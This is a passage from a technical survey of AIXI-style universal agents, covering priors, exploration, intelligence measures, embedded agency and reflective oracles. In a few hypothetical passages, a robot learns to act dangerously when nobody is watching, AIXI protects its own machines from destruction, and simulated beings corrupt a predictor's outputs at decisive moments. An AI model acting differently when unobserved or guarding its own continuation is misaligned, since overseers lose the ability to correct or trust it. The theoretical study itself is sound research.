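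The utility function must also give values to histories that end if we read the missing probability as the chance of death, but not if we read it as ignorance. On the ignorance reading, we can treat the hypothesis as a set of measures, one for each way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter then value a policy by its worst expected utility over the set, as infra-Bayesian agents do. If rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the policy's value is the same as on the death reading.

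The two can also disagree. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 probability of ending the percepts before the agent receives any reward for that step. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
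| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after the percepts stop gives a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the value of action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice. Normalisation removes the possibility that the percepts stop, which raises the value of action 2 further.

The worst-case rule avoids the odd effect of negative rewards. If we subtract 1 from every possible reward, the worst continuation gets worse by the same amount as everything else, so the agent's choices don't change. But Wyeth and Hutter grant that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism, and suggest that a better-justified form of normalisation might be preferable. The three treatments lead to different actions, and none of them follows from the mathematics of the mixture.

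### Predicting returns instead of environments

AIXI's hypotheses predict every percept in full, although the agent uses them only to work out its future rewards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts those rewards directly. A hypothesis in AIQI is a *return-predictor*, which takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the *return*, the discounted total reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. In the terms used earlier for partial hypotheses, a return-predictor treats observations as inputs and predicts only the labels.

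AIQI averages return-predictors with Bayesian weights. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. It never plans ahead or simulates a world. Because the agent learns the return from an action only $H$ steps later, Kim and Lee run $N$ separate mixtures in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each mixture makes a prediction every $N$ steps, so the return it last predicted has been observed by its next turn.

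Unlike an environment, the correct return-predictor describes AIQI's own future behaviour as well as how the environment responds. In the L and R example, the return from choosing R depends on whether the agent goes on choosing R afterwards. AIQI's future behaviour depends in turn on the mixture of return-predictors. Kim and Lee have to assume that this mixture contains the correct return-predictor, a condition called a *grain of truth*. They show that the condition can hold if the predictors have access to a reflective oracle.

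The main theorem is that, under that assumption, AIQI becomes nearly optimal. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, there are settings for which, with probability 1, AIQI's expected return eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from the same point. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and returns scaled from 0 to 1, it is enough to act at random once in a thousand steps, use 1,000 levels, and set $H=66$ and $N=104$.

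The proof first shows that the predicted returns become accurate. This relies on the random actions, which ensure that the agent keeps testing the alternatives. AIQI then almost always takes the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. Any remaining shortfall must come from later steps, where the same argument applies and the discount reduces its effect. If the agent could never gain more than 0.005 by changing a single action, then at a discount factor of 0.9 it could gain at most 0.05 by changing its whole policy.

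Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the mixture over environments, which is AIXI's policy. Both theorems concern the long run and give no limit on how long it takes to get there. In both, AIQI's performance is measured from whatever situation it has reached, so an agent whose random action has led it somewhere with no rewards counts as optimal from then on.

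AIQI is weaker than AIXI at learning from someone else's behaviour. Suppose the history comes from a player who often opens a door to a room with a prize but always walks past the prize. AIQI learns that opening the door leads to a low return, which was true of that player. An agent that models the environment can work out that it should open the door and take the prize. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy can become optimal in every environment of a class by learning from a given player's history, AIXI's policy does too. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases such a policy exists but AIQI doesn't come close to optimal.

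## Whether AIXI is an ideal of intelligence

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. We can measure it by an agent's total reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.
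3. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure.
4. So AIXI is the ideal that other agents approximate.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the first step into a formula. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of $\mu$. Each environment includes a goal, because its rewards determine what counts as success.

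The weights favour breadth over specialised skill. Suppose that chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. Perfect play then adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, far less than the one hundred-millionth or so added by earning an extra 0.01 in a 20-bit environment. Legg and Hutter therefore rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

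Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight in their measure of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. They also accept that an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In their example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note the intelligent answer is clearly "yes", but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

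*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg's objection applies here too, since the convergence theorems don't show that simple environments are common. The weights are chosen, and choosing different ones can change how agents rank.

The third step is true almost by definition. An agent's weighted total over all environments equals its expected reward in the mixture of those environments, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that expected reward. No agent can outscore AIXI if the score and AIXI use the same environments, weights and treatment of future rewards. But every other set of weights also has its own top agent, so to call AIXI the ideal, we need some merit that doesn't depend on the weights.

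### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Error bounds like those for prediction are impossible for agents that act, so Hutter turned to weaker standards. He proved that AIXI meets one of them, *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is also Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments, including a policy that always presses the same button. Any policy and a rival to it must first act differently after some finite history. A program can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like the first policy, and 0 forever to an agent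 that acts like the rival. The rival does worse in this environment, so it is not at least as good in every environment.

### Dogmatic priors

The example with the actions L and R shows how much the weights matter. L always gives a reward of 0.5, while R gives 0 in environment A (weight 0.8) and 1 in environment B (weight 0.2). An agent with at least five steps left tried R.

Now add an environment C with weight 1/2, which leaves A with 0.4 and B with 0.1. In C, L gives 0.5 as before, but a single R gives 0 and ends all reward for good. If the agent starts with R and goes back to L after a reward of 0, its expected total over $m$ steps is

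$$0.1\,m+0.4\times0.5\,(m-1)+0.5\times0=0.3\,m-0.2.$$

Always choosing L gives $0.5m$, which is more for every $m$. L also gives 0.5 in all three environments, so choosing it never provides evidence against C. The weights stay at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the same calculation favours L at every later step. If the agent is really in B, it gets half of the available reward for its whole life. (A weight of 1/6 for C would have been enough to cause this.)

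Leike and Hutter prove a general version. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$, and let $\nu$ be an environment that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Then

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

is also a universal mixture, for any small $\varepsilon$ above zero. They call its weights a *dogmatic prior*. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\nu$ keeps about 99% of the weight. If we scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1, deviating is worth less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as $\xi$ expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01.

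The policy can be very bad. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy does worse than guessing by coin toss.

In pure prediction, such a change of weights would hardly matter. The mixture $\xi'$ contains $\xi$ with weight 0.005, so by dominance its log loss can exceed that of $\xi$ by at most 7.6 bits, however long the sequence is. The invariance theorem for prediction therefore has no counterpart for AIXI's behaviour.

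The Legg–Hutter score is just as sensitive to the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score almost as low as possible when another machine supplies the weights. To give a particular AIXI a low score, they find its first action and put nearly all the weight on an environment where that action leads to reward 0 forever and every other action leads to reward 1 forever. There is also a machine on which doing nothing gets nearly the top score. They conclude that every remaining optimality property of AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the machine, which makes AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) maintains this conclusion "until new arguments for AIXI's optimality are put forward".

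### Can we rule out the bad machines?

These proofs use machines that nobody would choose in good faith. Legg and Hutter had already noted that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the remaining differences to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

The earlier restriction, that a machine and an ordinary one must each be able to imitate the other with a short program, excludes some bad cases. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter build a machine that first reads $m$ random bits and uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the agent's action for the other. The agent's choices then don't affect its expected reward, so every policy is optimal. This machine needs $m$ extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, so the restriction excludes it if the lifetime is long.

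It does not exclude dogmatic priors in general. A dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can imitate the ordinary machine with about seven extra bits. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of $\varepsilon$ and of the policy, which is short when the policy is as simple as "always choose L".

Training is another possible remedy. If a teacher made the agent choose R once and rewards continued, C would drop to zero. But a hypothesis in which R is harmless during training and ruinous afterwards would survive. One commenter in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* doubts that the agent could update away from such a prior during training.

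### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can fail even without a dogmatic prior. Hutter had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the key was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can avoid this problem.

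A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that L always gives a reward of 0.5, and that R gives 0 before some step $n$ and 1 from then on. The agent doesn't know $n$, and R may never start giving 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent gains an extra 10 in total if it tries R and finds that it gives 1, and loses 0.5 if the attempt fails. Trying R is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1/21.

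Each failed attempt rules out every starting date up to that point. The weights of the infinitely many possible dates have a finite sum, so if the agent keeps trying, the total weight of the remaining dates shrinks toward zero while "never" keeps its weight. Once the chance that R will ever yield reward drops below 1/21, trying R is not worthwhile, then or later. The agent chooses L from then on, and if R later starts to yield reward, it will never find out. The agent eventually gives up whatever the weights are, though they affect how soon.

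Lattimore and Hutter define two standards that such an agent might be expected to meet, and AIXI meets neither. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a class, its expected future reward gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from its current position. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this holds on average over time, which allows the agent to keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

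They also show that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard, at least under a computable discount. If R never gives a reward, a policy that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of R. But it then fails in another environment, which looks the same to the agent, where one long run of R after that point would bring a reward of 1 forever.

Lattimore and Hutter build an agent that meets the weak standard in every deterministic computable environment under ordinary discounting. The agent is similar to AIXI but has added bursts of exploration. If the reward at step $k$ instead has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent looks further ahead as time passes, and no policy meets even the weak standard.

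Randomness makes the strong standard achievable too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq that decides partly at random when to explore. They prove that Inq meets the strong standard with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it looks only a bounded number of steps ahead.

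### What the alternatives to AIXI can guarantee

One defence of AIXI is that it succeeds wherever a general agent can. Hutter proved that if a single policy approaches optimal behaviour in every environment of a class, then so does the Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are the environments in that class (the *self-optimising* theorem). Legg identified many classes for which such a policy exists, including *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In these, the agent moves between a fixed set of situations and can always return to any of them, so no mistake is permanent.

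The theorem doesn't cover AIXI with its full mixture. Consider two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, L leads to a reward of 1 forever and R to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are reversed. No policy can do well in both. The class of all computable environments contains many such pairs, so no policy approaches optimal behaviour in every environment in the class, and the theorem's condition fails. AIXI can fail to approach optimal behaviour even when the true environment is easy. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing the same slot machine forever, because the agent still gives enough weight to environments in which switching would be fatal.

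Optimism is one way to make an agent explore. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that picks the environment with the highest achievable reward among those still consistent with its history. It acts as if that environment were true until the evidence contradicts it. If there are finitely many environments and none involves chance, the agent eventually acts optimally. Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which its expected discounted reward is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. With three environments, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, there are at most about 318 such steps. Similar long-run results hold for some classes of environments that involve chance, but not for the infinite class of all computable environments.

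*Thompson sampling* does cover that class. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for it for enough steps to include most of the discounted future, and then draws again. In the example with A, B and C, each draw picks B with probability 0.1 until the agent has tried R, so the chance that it has never picked B after 50 draws is about 0.5%. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected shortfall in the agent's future reward tends to zero in every environment of any countable class, but they give no rate. They also proved that the agent's loss of reward per step, compared with someone who knew the environment from the start, tends to zero under further conditions, chiefly that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

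None of these guarantees protects an agent from C. The table compares the rewards per step in the long run:

| True environment | Best possible | AIXI | Optimistic agent or Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In C, the exploring agents lose everything but still count as asymptotically optimal, because these standards, like the theorems about AIQI, concern an agent's performance from whatever situation it has reached. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this flaw in their standards and think it may be unavoidable when an environment has traps. Leike and Hutter add that *BayesExp*, a version of AIXI with bursts of exploration, has to take actions that are, by its own estimates, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

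Under AIXI's weights, the exploring agents earn an average of $0.4\times0.5+0.1\times1=0.3$ per step, while AIXI earns 0.5. If C is a real danger, AIXI is being prudent. If C has its weight only because of an odd choice of machine, AIXI is giving up possible reward for no good reason. AIXI's definition does not distinguish these cases, so calling it the ideal agent requires defending its weights.

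### The interpreter between software and world

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the dependence on the machine reveals a deeper mistake. AIXI is software, and what software does in the world depends on the hardware that interprets it. If we swap the wires to a robot's two wheels, the same program will steer it into walls. Bennett therefore argues that no claim about the intelligence of software alone can be objective, and compares the belief that software can be intelligent on its own to Descartes's belief in a mind separate from the body.

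The objection conflates the reference machine in Leike and Hutter's theorems with the hardware that runs the agent. The reference machine determines how much weight each hypothesis gets, and need not be that hardware. We can also treat the robot's wiring as part of its environment. The program then has one definite expected reward with normal wiring and another with swapped wiring. But to combine these into a single score, we need weights for the two environments, so Bennett is right that the score isn't a property of the program alone.

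Bennett's alternative describes mind, body and world as parts of one system, in which the best learner chooses the least specific rule that fits its examples. If 2, 4 and 6 are all correct answers, it prefers the rule "any even number" to "2, 4 or 6". Bennett proves that a learner with this preference needs fewer examples than any other, but only for a fixed vocabulary of statements and on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. The vocabulary and the assumption about tasks look like the same kind of choice as a reference machine and its weights.

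### Intelligence with limited resources

Another objection concerns the first step of the argument. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The Legg–Hutter score doesn't account for resources, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. A program that takes a second per chess move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves but takes a thousand years for each.

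Legg and Hutter answer that a condition about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If limited resources are a basic fact about the world, every real agent has them anyway. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human learning ability more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But they regard getting the most intelligence from a given amount of computation as a key goal of AI research.

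This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of what an agent achieves. It's less convincing as a defence of AIXI as an ideal for real agents, which have to decide what to compute and when to stop. One of Leike and Hutter's proofs shows that an agent can get as close as we like to AIXI's score by looking up its actions in a large enough table. With a discount factor of 0.95 and scores scaled to a maximum of 1, a table of AIXI's actions for the first 90 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. The agent does no reasoning, though someone would first have to compile an astronomically large table. People who think that intelligence consists in finding good actions with little computation will not accept a measure that ranks this agent just below AIXI.

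The score is also hard to use in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that we can compute it only in the limit, so it doesn't directly provide a test.

### AIXI as an upper limit

AIXI still features in current thinking about advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter score to describe a scale of machine intelligence. On this scale, human-level AI is roughly as capable as a median person, and artificial superintelligence outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can only approach.

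Their formal claim is that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same weights, although other agents earn more in some environments. They say that they do not use the score literally, and that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. The objections about machines and exploration do not refute the formal claim.

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, but in the example with C it never starts exploring, even though it gives B a 10% chance. They also say that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because one machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, though they allow that the choice may matter in practice. That reasoning works for predicting data from a computable source, but the choice can matter forever for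 an agent with a dogmatic prior. As a remedy, they suggest training on as much relevant data as possible, which would help here only if the data showed what happens after someone chooses R.

The upper limit also applies only to an average over environments, so another system can do better than AIXI in a particular one. In B, a program that always chooses R gets twice as much reward as AIXI. A real system whose assumptions suited our world could likewise do better here. Genewein and colleagues mention the related criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for useful AI.

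They mainly use the scale to support the idea that machine intelligence can increase far beyond the human level. This requires only that agents much more capable than people are possible, not that AIXI is the best one. But the existence of a theoretical maximum doesn't show how close a physical machine could get to it.

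## Agents that are part of the world they model

AIXI's hypotheses describe a world that takes in actions and sends back percepts, but the machine that chooses the actions is not part of that world. This causes two problems. First, no hypothesis describes a world in which damage to AIXI's hardware changes how AIXI chooses. Second, a world that contains AIXI is too hard to compute to be one of AIXI's hypotheses, so realisability fails. A larger class of hypotheses could solve the second problem without solving the first.

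*Embedded Agency* (2019) also compares AIXI to a video-game player. The player has to keep every game he might be playing in his head, but he never has to think about himself, because his brain isn't in the game. A robot running AIXI would differ from this player because the computer it runs on would be part of the world it models.

### Damage to the hardware

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues against AIXI in a dialogue with an invented defender. The standard example is a robot that runs AIXI and drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. The robot could learn a lot about the computer beforehand, and could even have a sensor that reads the memory chips. But according to Bensinger, AIXI would still expect its future actions to follow from everything it remembers, whatever happened to the chips. Its planning formula assumes that it will make the best choice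 at every later step.

Much ordinary damage causes no trouble for AIXI. If a cut wire leaves an arm limp, a program can describe an environment in which commands to the arm do nothing. Bensinger posted replies from three anonymous AIXI researchers, one of whom argued more generally that if a change to the chip gives one action the effect of another, the result is a different computable environment, which AIXI already has among its hypotheses.

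The trouble starts with hypotheses in which the computer itself makes the choice. Suppose that hypothesis P simulates the room, the robot and the robot's computer (running a computable approximation of AIXI), and that the simulated circuits move the arm. The percepts in P then don't depend on the action that AIXI is considering, so P adds the same amount to the value of every action. Say that P has weight 0.9 and an expected total reward of 4. In a second hypothesis with weight 0.1, the anvil is harmless, and the total reward is 6 if AIXI drops it and 5 if not. The values are

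$$0.9\times4+0.1\times6=4.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\times4+0.1\times5=4.1,$$

so AIXI drops the anvil. P may describe perfectly what an anvil does to a computer, but it has no influence on the decision.

The defender in the dialogue suggests training the robot by lowering its reward whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger answers that this would teach the robot what its trainers believe to be deadly, and they may miss something. The robot might also accept a small punishment to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. Or it might notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and go to the cliff when nobody is watching.

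The anonymous researcher replies that every learner is in this position, since nobody knows what a falling anvil does until they somehow learn it. One reader of the dialogue remarked that only constant supervision had saved their children from such mistakes. Bensinger conceded in the comments that the criticism would be very wrong if AIXI began without a concept of death and eventually acquired one.

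Another reader proposed a test case in the same comments. Suppose that AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, which share their data. It can discover that when a machine is destroyed, it can no longer see or act in that city. It then seems unlikely to be careless about destroying all of them. If each loss puts some rewards out of reach, AIXI can extrapolate to the last machine without any theory of itself. It would predict that it could no longer see or act anywhere, rather than that its reasoning would end, but it would still protect the machine.

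A robot with a single computer would have to learn from milder tampering, and what it learns depends on how it records its actions. Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the computer. When the current is on, the computer outputs "right" even though AIXI's formula gives "left", and the arm moves right. AIXI compares two hypotheses: the current does nothing, or the current swaps the commands on their way to the arm.

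| Action in AIXI's record | Prediction if the current does nothing | Prediction if the current swaps commands | What AIXI concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| right (the actual output) | arm moves right | arm moves left | the current does nothing |
| left (the formula's choice) | arm moves left | arm moves right | the current swaps commands |

AIXI draws the wrong conclusion if its record of past actions contains the computer's actual output. To fix this, AIXI can work out what its formula would have chosen at each past step and use those choices as the record. It can then learn that small disturbances to the computer garble its commands, and infer that dropping an anvil on the computer would probably block them permanently. This gives AIXI a good enough reason to avoid anvils, even though it still treats the computer as something that carries its choices unreliably, not as their source.

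Hutter apparently expects something similar. According to a comment on Bensinger's dialogue by someone who had discussed the problem with Hutter, he thinks it will not matter in practice. A person writing a note can see their own hand, and an agent with a camera can likewise model its own body. The model might leave out only the part that produces and stores the action bits.

The dialogue's defender also argues that an agent with a better understanding of itself would presumably be a program, so AIXI's mixture would come to rely on it if it predicted better than its rivals. Bensinger replies that this program would first have to outpredict simpler ones that match it on everything so far but predict that life will go on as usual after the anvil. The convergence theorems don't help AIXI here, because they limit the total error but not when it occurs, and one error about an anvil is enough to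 destroy AIXI.

An AIXI that keeps the right records and has been through some harmless tampering could avoid the anvil, which makes the anvil problem a less decisive objection than it first appears. But its designers would have to provide both the records and the tampering, because AIXI's definition doesn't include them.

### Saying where the observer is

Bensinger says the difficulty arises because AIXI can't revise the rule that its percepts are whatever the environment program outputs. Bensinger would prefer an agent that assigns probabilities to *bridge hypotheses*, which connect its experiences with physical events, such as changes in the state of a camera.

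The programs in the mixture can already contain something like a bridge hypothesis. A program that simulates a whole universe isn't yet a hypothesis about anyone's data, because it also has to pick out the data of one observer. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, therefore splits a hypothesis into a program $q$, which generates the universe, and a program $s$, which extracts the observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the data so far, he selects the one with the smallest total length:

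$$\text{length}(q)+\text{length}(s).$$

Without the second term, a useless theory would rank first. A very short program writes out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, one after another. The resulting string contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe if a finite string can encode one. But stating where that recording begins takes about as many bits as the recording itself, so the theory predicts nothing.

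For an ordinary universe, finding the observer is surprisingly cheap. Hutter imagines sorting all the stars that have ever existed by age, and then giving the observer's star, planet and person by number:

| What to specify | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| the Sun | about $3\times10^{22}$ stars | 75 |
| the Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| one person | 7 billion people | 33 |

The total is 111 bits. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that. Multiplying the number of stars by a million would add only 20 bits. This is why a theory that puts us at a random spot in an enormous universe can beat one that puts us at the centre of a small one.

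Hutter's estimate leaves out the code that turns a person's physical state into a stream of sense data. That code could be long. Its length matters little when we compare two theories of physics that both need it, but matters more when we compare either theory with a hypothesis that produces the same data in some other way.

AIXI's hypotheses must also specify where the actions enter the universe. A program that simulates the robot's surroundings needs some place, such as the wires to the motors, where signals from outside override the simulated physics. No amount of detail about the camera in the observer program removes this exception to the simulated physics.

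In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve, and that these beings might take control of whatever part of their universe the program reads out. They could make the program predict our data well for a long time, then change its predictions when someone was about to use them for an important decision. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe, whereas the data that single out an important decision based on Solomonoff's predictor would take up at least a million bytes. A program of this kind might therefore be as short as one that simulates our universe and locates us in it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a computable universe can't compute the universal mixture, so it's unclear how they could search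 for the places where people use it. The bound on log loss also limits them, because a program that makes a confident false prediction loses most or all of its weight, although one false prediction at the right moment might be enough for their purposes. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, came to take the worry more seriously because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that any computer in the world is running it, but kept many reservations. The argument depends on guesses about which programs are shortest, and nobody has a way to check them.

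### Predicting actions and percepts together

A perfect treatment of cameras and wires would not solve the problem of computability. AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, but its choices are not, because they depend on comparing expected rewards that programs can only approximate. If two copies of AIXI interact, the percepts of each depend on the actions of the other. No environment in the hypothesis class produces those percepts, so the convergence theorem does not apply to either copy.

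In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to put the agent into its own hypotheses. They write the history as one long sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ of actions and percepts, and predict it with Solomonoff's ordinary mixture, $\xi_U$. *Joint AIXI* is the agent that plans with the resulting predictions,

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}a_t).$$

Every hypothesis now assigns probabilities to the actions as well, so taking an action changes the hypotheses' weights. If joint AIXI decided to stroke the kitten in the earlier example, it would become more confident that it was infected.

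Joint AIXI can fail at a simple task. Suppose that actions and percepts are single bits, and that the environment returns each action as the next percept. AIXI's usual mixture includes this environment. If the environment's weight is $2^{-10}$, then by dominance the product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to the percepts never falls below 1/1,024, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter show that for joint AIXI's mixture there is a sequence of actions along which this product falls to zero. They derive this from the theorem about sequences in which every bit appears twice, since the copying environment produces such sequences. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's.

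Normalisation helps here too. If the environment is deterministic and the percepts never stop, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct percept converges to 1, whatever the actions are. (By Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorem, the errors can still add up to infinity.)

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also works for environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether the failure would ever happen to a real joint AIXI, because the bad sequence of actions comes from an imaginary adversary and the agent's own policy may never produce it.

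They also mention a compromise that converts each hypothesis about the joint sequence into an environment before averaging, so the percepts alone determine the weights. This mixture dominates AIXI's usual one, so it does learn the copying environment. They think Hutter was justified in inventing a separate mixture for environments, because it is so hard to prove anything about joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI also has hypotheses about its own actions, but its true policy is still not among them.

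### How a reflective oracle works

As in prediction, a device that solves the halting problem does not help. An agent that averages over programs with such a device always needs a more powerful device than theirs, so the agent is not among the programs it considers.

This comes from a familiar kind of self-reference. Suppose programs could query a device that correctly predicts any program's output. We could then write a program that queries the device for the program's own output and returns 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 if the prediction is 0, so either prediction would be wrong.

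A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random. It works as follows:

1. A question consists of a program $T$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $T$ may toss coins, and it may put questions to the same oracle.
2. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle must answer "yes". If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, it must answer "no".
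3. In all other cases the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes".

Suppose the contrarian program queries the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle returns "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle is allowed to answer randomly at this threshold, so its answers are consistent with the program's behaviour. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the oracle has to return "yes" with probability 0.3, which makes the program output 1 with probability 0.7. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once.

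Programs that never finish don't cause a contradiction either. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for every $p$ below 0.3 and "no" for every $p$ above 0.5, but can give either answer in between. Trying different values of $p$ gives a single probability for 1, somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so the hypotheses become measures, and there is no need to interpret missing probability as either death or ignorance. But another reflective oracle might divide the 0.2 differently.

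The same freedom keeps the oracle from solving the halting problem. Suppose a program outputs 1 if some machine halts and runs forever if it doesn't. When asked whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, the oracle must return "yes" if the machine halts, but it may also return "yes" if the machine never halts.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that an ordinary computer can make successive guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle therefore has a randomised anytime algorithm, which is better than anyone has shown for AIXI itself.

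The oracle lets an agent compare two actions whose values it can't calculate exactly. Scale the rewards so that all values lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that action R is worth 0.6 and action L is worth 0.5. We can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1+0.6-0.5)=0.55,$$

and ask the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is "yes", so the agent picks R. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle might answer at random. This does no harm, because both actions are then equally good.

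The best policy for a mixture over programs with a reflective oracle is also a program with a reflective oracle, so the agent no longer needs more computational power than its hypotheses have. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the class of environments now includes ones that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

### Agents that predict one another

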